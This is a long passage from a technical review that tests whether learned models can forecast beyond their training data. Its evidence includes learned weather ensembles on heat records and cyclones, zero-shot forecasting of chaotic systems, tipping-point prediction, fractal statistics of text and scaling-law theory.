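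Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They used the operational analysis as the reference for what happened, and counted a temperature as a heat record if it exceeded ERA5's maximum for that place, month and hour from 1979 to 2017. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than any member of the physics-based ensemble predicted. The figure was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than any of the 50 physics-based members predicted even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near it.

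An ensemble could also miss fewer records by predicting heat all the time, so the comparison also covered false alarms. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. WeatherNext 2 also predicted about as many records as occurred, whereas 1.48 records occurred for each one the physics-based ensemble predicted.

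Much of the physics-based ensemble's trouble arose because its forecasts were too similar to one another and some were biased. After a standard statistical correction based on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, only 9% to 16% of records exceeded the forecasts of all its members, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. But the corrected ensemble predicted nearly 1.4 times as many records as occurred, and its Brier score improved by only 14%.

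The results again depended on which dataset was the reference. The operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the learned ensembles lost much of their lead, and three days ahead the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the reverse pattern in 2020, winning when scored against ERA5 and losing badly when scored against the operational analysis. "Distribution in, distribution out" is accurate in this respect, because each model had learned the peculiarities of its own dataset.

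Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles again did better than the physics-based ensemble, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. About half of the station records were higher than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Both kinds of model miss local peaks because their forecasts are for areas of many square kilometres.

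Van Velthoven and colleagues tested thresholds further past the record, up to two standard deviations beyond it (measured by how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year). They compared four learned ensembles with a physics-based ensemble, using ERA5 as the main reference. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better at the record and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. This lead should have shrunk if the learned models' forecasts were capped at the extremes in their training data.

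However, the larger lead came mostly from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred, perhaps because its typical temperatures differ from those of ERA5, which defined the records. In the only 28 cases where such heat occurred, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. The result for cold is more convincing. In the 203 cases equally far beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's error in the extreme range was 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble. For wind, one learned ensemble stayed ahead of the physics-based ensemble throughout, two fell slightly behind it at the most extreme threshold in ten-day forecasts, and a small version of GenCast was behind from the start.

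These studies show that learned models can predict local records, but they leave more open than their titles suggest. Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature in a single year, and temperature is easier to forecast than rain or wind because it varies smoothly. More importantly, all the records were local. Forty degrees was unprecedented in London but is common in Baghdad, and a global model trains on data from both. The models may have succeeded through translocation, as in Dubai, so these results don't show that a model could forecast heat that no place on Earth has had. Repeating the removal experiment with a probabilistic model would test that more directly.

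### Better tracks, weaker winds

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 journal articles and found that learned models mostly do better than physics-based models on hot and cold extremes and on the tracks of tropical cyclones. Results for extreme rain are mixed, and physics-based models tend to be better at estimating an event's intensity. Messori and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues about record-breaking events, but their review covered only published articles, so it excluded the two October studies. Some of the largest and most consistent gains came from combining the two approaches, for instance by using a learned model to correct a physics-based forecast.

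Tropical cyclones show the division most clearly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the places where the storm went. By this measure, FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. The operational version of GenCast beat it on 78%. In the earlier years, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat it on 68%. FGN was also better at locating the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure.

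Both learned models underestimated the peak winds of the 2025 storms in short- and medium-range forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. The likely reason is again the training data, because ERA5 underestimates the winds of tropical cyclones. Developers trained both models first on ERA5 and then briefly on the operational analysis, where the storms are stronger, but the models' winds and pressures stayed closer to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove the cause. If ERA5 is the cause, better training data could correct the weak winds, and the error doesn't show that learned models are unable to represent strong storms.

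The forecast storms were also realistic in that those with lower pressure tended to have stronger winds, as in nature. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the storms by wind and by pressure, so that a general tendency to forecast them too weak would not affect the result, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. The correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. FGN learned this relation even though its training score treats each variable and each place separately. This test is looser than the wind-balance test that FourCastNet failed, which applies at every distance from the centre.

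### Searching for storms that have not happened

Sun and colleagues note that learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones. This speed could help researchers search for dangerous weather that is possible but has not yet occurred, most simply by generating an enormous number of forecasts and examining the worst. But if a model's storms get little stronger than those in its training data, as happened with FourCastNet, generating more forecasts will not uncover the stronger storms that could occur.

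A model built to generate extreme storms can do better. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which generates a whole storm's rainfall from its beginning. Its developers set a boundary for extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity and removed all 96 storm records beyond it from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They then gave StormGen the first rainfall of each removed storm and a general instruction to produce an extreme one. Many of the generated storms fell beyond the boundary, extending toward the longest and most intense of the removed storms. This result counts against the strong version of Casado's claim, although a new combination of duration and intensity is a smaller extrapolation than a new intensity. The test also does not establish how often such storms should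 occur, which engineers need to know to design drains.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) search more directly for starting states that lead to a chosen disaster. As with any neural network, a computer can calculate how each number in their weather model's starting state affects the forecast. They define a loss that measures how far the forecast is from the disaster, then repeatedly make small changes to the starting state to reduce that loss. In 2022, Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic. With small changes to the starting state, the model forecast that Fiona would instead turn west and strike the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The method also worked for four other hurricanes.

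Such a search finds errors in the model as readily as real dangers, since either can lower the loss. Keeping the changes small ensures that the starting state is plausible, and Hakim and Agrawal report that their storm had a warm core, as tropical cyclones do, but neither proves that the atmosphere could produce it. Sun and colleagues found that a few forecasts by the networks trained without strong cyclones reached 970 hPa only because the simulated atmosphere had become unstable and was about to break down. Judged by pressure alone, those forecasts would have counted as successes. A stronger check is to start a physics-based model from the altered state and see whether the same storm develops.

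In rare-event sampling, the physics-based model produces the storms and the learned model only guides the search. A thousand ordinary simulated seasons would probably not contain an event that occurs in one season out of 10,000. Researchers instead pause all thousand simulations at four points. At each pause, they keep the tenth that seem closest to the event, replace the rest with slightly altered copies of these, and divide every simulation's weight in the final statistics by ten. If each stage really has a one-in-ten chance, the event will occur in most of the final simulations, each with a weight of 1 in 10,000. The whole process takes about as much computing as a thousand ordinary seasons. Many of the final simulations share ancestors, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

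The difficult part is identifying which simulations are likely to produce the event. Sun and colleagues suggest using quick forecasts from a learned model, and *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines a learned emulator with PlaSim, a physics-based climate model. If the learned model's forecasts are poor, the search wastes computing time, but the storms still follow the climate model's equations and the weights still give the right probabilities on average. The results are only as realistic as the climate model.

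Both Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues propose adding these storms to the training data of learned forecasting models. The models could then train on weather that is absent from the historical record but can be simulated with the equations.

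## Can a learned model forecast a chaotic system it has never seen?

Learned weather models train on decades of data from the same atmosphere they forecast. Zero-shot forecasting is a stricter test of Casado's claim, because the model must continue a short record from a system that was not in its training data. Researchers have run this test on thousands of simulated chaotic systems, for which they know the right answer and control the training data.

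### What chaos limits

Casado used "nonlinearity" to mean what is usually called chaos. A system is nonlinear if its response is not proportional to what acts on it, and many nonlinear systems are easy to forecast. For example, a pendulum is nonlinear because the force that pulls it back depends on the sine of its angle, yet a pendulum clock keeps time for years. A chaotic system also follows fixed rules, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially.

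The standard example is a drastically simplified model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The products xz and xy make it nonlinear. A small error δ in the starting state grows on average as δe^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, about 0.9 for this system. The error therefore reaches a tolerance Δ after a time

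T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

With a measurement error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 1, the forecast lasts about 7.7 time units. Reducing the measurement error a thousandfold only doubles that, to 15.4. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which errors grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but their Lyapunov time is about five million years, so chaos does not hinder eclipse prediction.

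A model that can no longer predict a chaotic system's path can still predict its long-run statistics. Forecasters make the same distinction between weather and climate. The Lorenz system never repeats itself, but it stays within a bounded set of states, its attractor, and visits each part of it with a stable long-run frequency. A model can therefore be wrong about x at time 100 and still be right about how often x exceeds 15.

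### Forecasting by copying

In *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested Chronos, an Amazon forecasting model that turns a series of numbers into tokens and continues it as a language model continues text. Its developers had trained it on about 100 billion observations from 42 sources, with no chaotic systems among them. Zhang and Gilpin took 135 chaotic systems from the scientific literature and started each from 20 states. They gave Chronos 512 points of one variable at a time, covering about 17 Lyapunov times, and had it forecast the next ten Lyapunov times.

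The larger versions of Chronos stayed within roughly 35% of the true value for up to about one Lyapunov time. Zhang and Gilpin also trained several conventional models on each system separately, using the same 512 points, and only one, a network called NBEATS, forecast about as well as Chronos. Even after its forecasts diverged from the true path, Chronos reproduced the shape of the attractor fairly well.

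One Lyapunov time is a short forecast. By the formula above, a forecast that lasts that long behaves as if it had begun with an error 37% as large as the tolerance. A program that had the equations, and the starting state to 16 digits, would last about 37 Lyapunov times. Chronos lacked the equations and was given only one variable, so its forecasts failed well before chaos alone would have ended them.

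Chronos did best when the end of the record resembled an earlier stretch of it, and it got worse when the researchers made the system's behaviour drift, so that the past no longer repeated. It seemed to be copying. In a second paper, *Context Parroting* (2025), Zhang and Gilpin wrote a program that does nothing else:

1. Take the last D points of the record.
2. Compute their distance from every earlier stretch of D points.
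3. Choose the closest stretch.
4. Copy whatever followed it. If the copy reaches the end of the record, start it again.

If D = 2 and the record is 3, 7, 9, 4, 1, 3, 7, then the last two points match the first two. The forecast is therefore 9, 4, 1, 3, 7, followed by the same five numbers again.

This program has no learned parameters, yet on the 135 systems it had smaller errors than Chronos and five other pretrained models and matched the attractors better. It used about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did. It also ranked in the top three by every main measure on heartbeats, electronic circuits, coupled oscillators and a turbulent flow, although two learned models had slightly smaller errors on the turbulence. Chronos did better than the program when the record was short, perhaps because Chronos can continue a local trend.

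The horizon formula explains why copying works on chaotic systems. If the closest earlier state is a distance δ from the present one, the two futures separate at the rate λ, and the copy stays useful for a time T. A longer record contains closer matches, so T increases. Zhang and Gilpin show that δ shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the record and d is the fractal dimension of the attractor. For the Lorenz system, d is about 2, so a record ten times as long reduces δ by a factor of about 3.2 and extends the forecast by about 1.3 time units.

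Earlier successes are therefore weak evidence that forecasting models had learned anything general about dynamics. Zhang and Gilpin argue that a model that can't beat parroting has arguably failed to learn the physics. Parroting is also the purest case of "distribution in, distribution out", since a copy can't contain a value that the record lacks. But the distribution it reproduces comes from the record in the prompt, not from the training data.

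The same calculation shows that learned weather models can't work by copying. The atmosphere has so many dimensions that close matches between its states almost never occur. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting from close matches would take about 10^30 years of records. Learned models forecast the weather well after training on about 40 years, so they must have learned how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next.

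### Training on thousands of artificial systems

A model that learns to copy when trained on ordinary data might learn more when trained on many chaotic systems. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) started with 129 known chaotic systems and set aside 20 for testing. They randomly changed the parameters of the rest, coupled systems in pairs so that one drove the other, and discarded every result that settled down, repeated itself or ran off to infinity. This gave them about 20,000 new systems for training. They tested on 9,300 systems derived from the 20 they had set aside. Their model, a transformer with 21 million parameters, forecast these systems better than Chronos did, even after they trained Chronos further on the same training data.

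The variety of the training systems mattered more than the amount of data. Lai and colleagues made eight training sets of equal size, ranging from 156 systems with 128 starting states each to 20,000 systems with one each, and the error on unseen systems fell as the number of systems rose. *ChaosNexus* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that more data from the same systems hardly helped. Similarly, in the regression experiments described earlier, transformers could solve new tasks only after training on enough different ones.

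Panda was trained only on systems with three variables, but it could still forecast two systems that vary in space as well as time: a model of a flame front and the whirls that form in a flow behind a cylinder. It did better on both than two networks that Lai and colleagues had trained on the first part of each system's data. In very long forecasts, though, Panda drifts toward the average of the series and stops oscillating.

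*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) instead aims to reproduce a system's long-term behavior. Its model, DynaMix, has about 10,000 parameters and was trained on 34 systems. It combines several small recurrent networks, each a rule for getting from one state to the next. At every step, another network compares the current state with the observed data and sets each rule's weight. During training, the researchers let the model run on its own predictions and corrected it only at intervals, so that it had to learn to stay on the attractor.

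Given a record of the Lorenz system, DynaMix generated trajectories with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.96, close to the 0.87 that Hemmer and Durstewitz give as the true value. The exponent for Chronos was 0.02, about what a repeating copy would produce. In a two-variable system that settles into a cycle, DynaMix also found the cycle from starting states outside the range of the record, which it could not have done by copying. Although it had trained only on simulations, it reproduced the long-run behaviour of human brain recordings better than four larger forecasting models, but Chronos was clearly better on road traffic.

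Zhang and Gilpin nevertheless found that parroting outperformed DynaMix on their 135 systems. They gave every model one variable at a time, so DynaMix couldn't use the links between variables that it was designed to use. Liu and colleagues made a broader comparison on Panda's 9,300 test systems, using records of 512 points. They included their own model, ChaosNexus, which reads the record at several time scales. They trained it on Panda's systems and penalized it when its forecasts visited the wrong states. Their measure of path error runs from 0 to 200, and a forecast of 2 when the true value is 1 scores 67.

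| Error (lower is better) | ChaosNexus | Panda | DynaMix | Parroting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, 128 steps | 68.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 92.1 |
| Path, 512 steps | 100.3 | 102.3 | 103.0 | 114.4 |
| Long-run distribution of states | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Fractal dimension | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Energy | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 0.65 |

The three models trained on chaotic systems forecast the path better than parroting does, and the differences among them are within the margins of error. The long-run results are mixed, since parroting comes closest on fractal dimension and energy. This is reasonable evidence that training on many systems teaches a model to do more than copy, and that the skill carries over to systems it has not seen. But the test systems were generated in the same way as the training systems, the path errors are large even over 128 steps, and parroting would improve with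 a longer record.

### Regimes that the data do not contain

All these tests give the model a record of the behaviour it has to forecast, but many systems can also behave in ways that their record doesn't show. A nerve cell, for example, may rest or fire repeatedly depending on its starting state. Each of these behaviours has its own attractor, and the starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves that learners without suitable built-in assumptions generally can't reconstruct a basin if they have no data from it.

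For example, under the rule dx/dt = x − x³, every positive state moves toward 1 and every negative state toward −1. If all the data come from positive states, a rule that equals x − x³ for positive x and x for negative x fits them just as well. Its two pieces join smoothly at zero, but it sends every negative state toward minus infinity. More data from positive states cannot distinguish the two rules. If a learner considers only cubic polynomials, however, only x − x³ fits, so the learner also predicts the negative states correctly. As with the river gauge, the extrapolation depends on an assumption that did not come from the data.

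A related problem is predicting a tipping point, where a slow change in conditions destroys the attractor itself. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) studies this in a food-chain model in which the numbers of prey, consumers and predators fluctuate chaotically. When the environment's capacity K exceeds about 0.99976, the fluctuations continue for a while and then the predators die out. The researchers trained networks on data from K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, where no collapse occurs. They gave each network K as an input, then raised K step by step to see at what value the network would predict a collapse.

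Reservoir computers, an older design in which the internal connections are random and fixed and training adjusts only the output, predicted a collapse in every trial, on average at K = 0.99986. Transformers, which had about a thousand times as many trainable parameters and far more data, predicted one in only 38% of trials, at about K = 1.15. That error was 15 times the distance between the threshold and the nearest training value. The transformers almost never predicted the collapse in a model of a power grid, and never did in a model of light in an optical cavity. The reservoir computers predicted it every time in both models.

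Both kinds of network had forecast the training regimes well, so the difference arose outside the training data, as it did for the two transformers in the hidden Markov experiment. Zhai and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that the difference arises because a reservoir computer is itself a dynamical system, whose own attractor can vanish as K changes, while a transformer learns patterns that continue recent oscillations.

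The reservoir computers' success is a counterexample to the strong version of Casado's claim. The systems were chaotic, the collapse was absent from the data and mattered more than any detail of the path, and the researchers had fixed the measure of novelty in advance. But the systems were small and free of noise, and the researchers specified for the networks which condition was changing and by how much, which an ecologist seldom knows. Zero-shot models have not achieved anything similar. Hemmer and Durstewitz acknowledge that DynaMix still fails on tipping points, and Zhai and colleagues found that pretrained forecasting models predicted collapse poorly.

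### "Longer than normal simulation"

On The Cognitive Revolution, Casado proposed a test of his own, whether models can "simulate systems for a period of time longer than normal simulation". His example was Rayleigh–Taylor mixing, which occurs when a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one. Ripples at the boundary grow into fingers and then into turbulence. At first a ripple of wavelength w grows at the rate

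√(2πAg/w),

where g is gravity and A is the difference between the two densities divided by their sum. A ripple one centimetre long therefore grows ten times as fast as one a metre long, as long as viscosity and surface tension are negligible.

This is worse than the chaos of the Lorenz equations, where a better measurement always buys more time. Suppose that an error in the largest whirls takes a time τ to spread to whirls twice as wide, and that each halving of the width shortens this time by a factor of √2, as the formula suggests. An error that starts in the tiniest whirls then needs at most

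τ(1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + …) ≈ 3.4τ

to reach the same size. Measuring ever smaller whirls adds less and less, and the total never exceeds 3.4τ. Lorenz made an argument of this kind about the atmosphere in 1969. Meteorologists call it the real butterfly effect, and it is the main reason for thinking that detailed weather forecasts have a limit, usually put at about two weeks.

Learned weather models do not show this effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues started sets of forecasts from slightly different states and measured how quickly the forecasts diverged. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In learned models, small differences grew at the same moderate rate as large ones. The learned models are still chaotic, but in the same way as Lorenz's three-equation system.

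To find the cause, the researchers used a later system by Lorenz that couples 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, to 256 fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on different parts of its output. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at intervals ten times the solver's time step, forecast those variables well and lacked the butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every step showed error growth much like the butterfly effect, and their forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error. The coarse training data therefore caused both the accuracy and the missing butterfly effect. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average influence of the small scales without the rapid error growth that comes from simulating them.

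The same pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour version were useful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the hourly version, where small errors grew more like they do in physics-based models. This evidence is weaker because the hourly version takes 24 steps to cover each day and so has more chances to add its own errors. The hourly version also produced more fine detail than its training data contain.

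Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct past weather from later weather. When a computer solves the equations of a system with friction backward in time, the solution grows without limit, but the networks recovered the weather up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for forecasts. They had evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

Whether learned models pass Casado's test depends on what "longer" means. If it means more simulated time for the same amount of computation, learned weather models pass easily because they run much faster than physics-based ones. That comparison leaves out the computation needed to produce the training data, so a learned model saves computation overall only if people use it many times. For a system as small as Lorenz's, a learned model saves none. ChaosNexus takes about 0.12 seconds for 512 steps, and an ordinary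 program can solve the three equations at least as fast.

Casado more probably meant that a model should stay close to the real system for longer than a conventional simulation can. GenCast's lead over the physics-based ensemble on nearly all targets indicates that learned models have met this standard too for large-scale weather. They do this by leaving out fine detail, so Casado might not accept them as simulations. But conventional weather models also replace clouds and small eddies with approximate formulas, and people judge both kinds of model by the same forecasts.

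No method, learned or not, can follow every detail of a chaotic system past the limit that error growth sets. Today's learned models also can't show that this limit is further off than meteorologists think. Forecasts from Pangu-Weather's daily version that start with minute differences stay similar for too long, which would wrongly suggest that better measurements could extend the forecast indefinitely. When the starting errors are of realistic size, they grow at similar rates in learned and physics-based models, so underestimating the growth of minute errors does little harm to everyday forecasts.

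Casado's example, Rayleigh–Taylor mixing, is a harder case than the fluid flows on which Panda and ChaosNexus did well. Whirls behind a cylinder form at fairly regular intervals, and Liu and colleagues first compressed that flow to 16 numbers. Rayleigh–Taylor mixing has no such rhythm, and the mixed layer keeps widening, so the past never quite repeats and copying it is of little use. A fair version of his test would compare a model's forecast of the layer's width, or of how well the fluids have mixed, with the forecast of a conventional simulation that starts from the same measurements.

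## Does a fractal world defeat learning from data?

Rayleigh–Taylor mixing produces whirls of every size, and Casado thinks the whole world is like this. If the world has new structure at every scale, no single level of description is enough, and a machine would have to "find the right level of abstraction" for each problem, as he put it on The Cognitive Revolution. He thinks this difficulty doesn't arise with text because human concepts have already made the world "less self similar".

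### Self-similarity

An object is self-similar if its parts have the same structure as the whole. A simple example is the Cantor set. To build it, you remove the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Either half of the result, magnified by a factor of three, is an exact copy of the whole.

The fractal dimension measures how fast detail appears as one looks more closely. If it takes N(τ) pieces of length τ to cover an object, the dimension is

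D = −log N(τ) / log τ, as τ approaches zero.

It takes 2^n pieces of length 3^(−n) to cover the Cantor set, so its dimension is D = log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63. An unbroken line takes 3^n such pieces, so its dimension is 1. Benoit Mandelbrot estimated a dimension of 1.25 for the coast of Britain, so halving the ruler's length makes the measured coast about 19% longer.

Structure at every scale does not by itself make something hard to learn. The Cantor set has endless detail, yet one sentence describes how to build it. Casado used "fractal" for two different situations. In one, the world has the same statistical properties at every scale, which should make it easier to learn. In the other, a cell and a planet each take a lifetime to study because they are different, which is not self-similarity.

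In nature, self-similarity is usually statistical. A random walk stretched a hundredfold in time and tenfold in height looks like any other random walk. Its steps can follow a bell curve, so self-similarity does not require heavy tails. Nor does it require chaos, since the steps are random. Conversely, independent draws from a Pareto distribution are heavy-tailed but have no pattern in time. Chaos and fractal structure can also occur together, as in the Lorenz system, whose attractor is a fractal.

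The Hurst exponent H, named after a hydrologist who studied the Nile, describes how the spread of a sum grows with its length. If the sum of n steps has a standard deviation proportional to n^H, independent steps give H = 0.5. A higher value means that high steps tend to follow high ones, as wet years follow wet years. With steps of standard deviation 1, the sum of 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of 100 if H is 0.5 and about 630 if H is 0.7. When this scaling is exact, the correlation between the total of the last n steps and the total of the next n is

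2^(2H−1) − 1,

whatever n is. For H = 0.7 it is 0.32. A learner that has measured it over days therefore knows it for centuries, provided that the scaling continues that far.

### Is text simpler than the world?

In *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024) measured these exponents in English text. They used the loss of PaLM2-L, a large Google language model, on each token to measure how surprising that token was. They rescaled the losses to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then added them up along the text. The running total rises through surprising passages and falls through predictable ones.

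The total was roughly self-similar. Multiplying the length of text by τ multiplied the total by about τ^0.59, which corresponds to a fractal dimension of 1.41. Surprising paragraphs alternate with predictable ones much as surprising sentences do. The Hurst exponent was 0.70, near the values other researchers have found for rainfall and river flow. It was highest for computer code, at 0.79, and exactly 0.50 for a collection of mathematics exercises, in which each document is a list of unrelated questions.

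They estimated H as 0.70 from the distance between the highest and lowest points of the running total. When they measured directly how the spread of the total grows with length, the exponent was 0.49, about what independent steps would give. The two exponents would agree in an ideal self-similar process, so the evidence that text has long-range dependence is weaker than 0.70 suggests.

Casado's claim that text is less self-similar still needs amending. Text has structure at more than one scale, and a model that predicts it well has to follow sentences, paragraphs and arguments together. But Alabdulmohsin and colleagues examined only the first 2,000 or so tokens of each document, about eight pages. That is a far narrower range of scales than in the physical world, where a planet is about a trillion times as wide as a cell. They also measured where text is surprising, not what it means. A description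 of a forest can have a fractal pattern of surprise and still leave out nearly everything about the forest, so Casado's point that language loses information still holds.

"Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction" suggests that fractal text helps explain why predicting the next token teaches a model about larger structures. The paper's own experiment did not support this. Three models trained on passages of up to 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens respectively, and the longer passages brought no general improvement on tests of language and reasoning.

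### From one scale to another

If a process is self-similar, what a model learns at one scale should apply at the others. Alvez, Furtlehner and Landes (2026), in *Learning and extrapolating scale-invariant processes*, propose to test this by training a network on events below a certain size and evaluating it on larger ones.

Their simpler system is a random landscape made of waves of all lengths, in which the longest are the highest. In one task, every wave shifted by an amount that depended on its length, and networks had to predict the new landscape. A U-Net, a standard design for images, learned only the long waves. So did a Riesz network, whose operations work the same way at every magnification. The cause was spectral bias. Long waves account for most of the squared error, so training corrects them first and hardly touches the short ones. A third network, which processed each wave separately,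 learned all the waves in its training data but did poorly on lengths left out of it.

The other task was to shrink the landscape slightly and rotate it by 45 degrees. Alvez and colleagues built a network that uses Fourier–Mellin coordinates, in which rescaling and rotation become simple shifts. Each of its weights applies to all scales. They trained it on landscapes of 64 by 64 points from which they had removed every wave longer than about three points. Given complete landscapes, it predicted the long waves almost as well as a version trained with those waves included. The paper reports extrapolation by a factor of more than 100, but the longest wave that fits in such a landscape is 64 points, which gives a factor of about 17 by the paper's own formula.

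Even a factor of 17 is far outside the training distribution by a measure fixed in advance, and the system is fractal, so this is another counterexample to the strong version of Casado's claim. The counterexample is artificial because the researchers knew the transformation and chose coordinates to suit it. The Riesz network also had scale symmetry built in, but of a less suitable kind, and it failed completely at this task.

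Their second system, a sandpile, was hard for all their networks. Grains fall one at a time on a grid of 32 by 32 sites. A site with more than four grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. Most avalanches are tiny, and a few cover much of the grid. Given the number of grains on each site just before an avalanche, each network had to predict which sites would topple. The Riesz network scored 0.925 and the U-Net 0.922, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Both had trained on avalanches of every size, so the scores do not measure extrapolation, which Alvez and colleagues regard as an open problem for sandpiles.

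The difficulty is getting from the fine scale to the coarse one. For the landscapes, a known rule rescales the waves. In a sandpile, the average height of a block of sites is a poor guide to whether an avalanche will cross it, because that depends on how the grains are arranged. Predicting it requires a new variable, such as whether the block is ready to pass sand to its neighbours, and physicists have only approximate rules for how that variable behaves at larger scales. This is Casado's problem of finding the right level of abstraction, and it arises even though the sandpile's own rules can be stated in two sentences.

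Networks have handled some easier cases. In percolation, each site of a grid is open with a certain probability, and the question is whether open sites connect one side to the other. *Neural Renormalization Group Flow for Percolation* (2026) describes a network that uses the same weights at every scale and extrapolates to grids larger than those it was trained on. *Dreaming up scale invariance via inverse renormalization group* (2025) covers a model of a magnet at the temperature where patches of all sizes coexist. Networks with as few as three adjustable parameters filled in fine detail from a coarse picture of the magnet, well enough to reproduce how the magnet's magnetic and thermal properties change with size.

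### When each scale brings something new

Cells and planets don't follow the same pattern, so a model has to learn something different about each. Suppose knowledge forms a tree in which every topic splits into ten narrower ones, each needed a tenth as often. Level m then has 10^m topics, each with a frequency proportional to 10^(−m), so the frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive the slow fall in loss caused by many rare kinds of case, and extend the reasoning to model size. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills and facts, that a model either has or lacks each one, and that it learns the most useful first. If the kth most useful skill matters in a fraction of cases proportional to k^(−(1+α)), a model with the first n skills has an avoidable loss roughly proportional to n^(−α).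 If each skill also takes a threshold number of examples to learn, the number of skills grows with the number of examples D as D^(1/(1+α)), and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

Michaud and colleagues found that the loss of Pythia language models fell as the number of parameters to the power −0.083. In their theory, α is 0.083 if every skill takes up equal room in the network. A model trained on ten times as much data would then learn 8.4 times as many skills, but its avoidable loss would fall by only 16%, because the new skills are so rarely needed.

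They checked the mechanism on an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones added up to an odd number. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. On real text, however, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of one, so most predictions would have to draw on several skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. *Scaling laws and representation learning in simple hierarchical languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi, 2025) instead derives scaling laws directly from the hierarchical structure of artificial languages.

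If the theory of Michaud and colleagues is right, Casado is right that no dataset will ever cover everything. A skill that is needed once in a billion cases and takes 100 examples to learn requires a dataset of 100 billion examples, and there are always rarer skills. But learning doesn't stop at any particular scale, and developers can choose their data. If they make that skill a hundred times as common in the training set, the model needs only a billion examples. The theory may also overestimate the data needed, because it treats every skill as separate and so leaves out the transfer between scales that the Fourier–Mellin network relied on.

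### Earthquakes

Earthquakes are heavy-tailed in size, clustered in time and roughly self-similar, and their extremes matter because of the damage they do. According to the Gutenberg–Richter law, the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m is proportional to 10^(−bm), with b usually near 1. Earthquakes one magnitude larger are therefore about ten times rarer, but each releases about 32 times as much energy. This gives energy a tail exponent of about 2/3, so low that the average energy would be infinite if earthquake size had no upper limit.

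The same law lets seismologists use small earthquakes to estimate the frequency of large ones. A region with 100 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more per decade should have about one of magnitude 7 or more per century, even if none is on record. The estimate fails near the largest magnitude that the local faults can produce.

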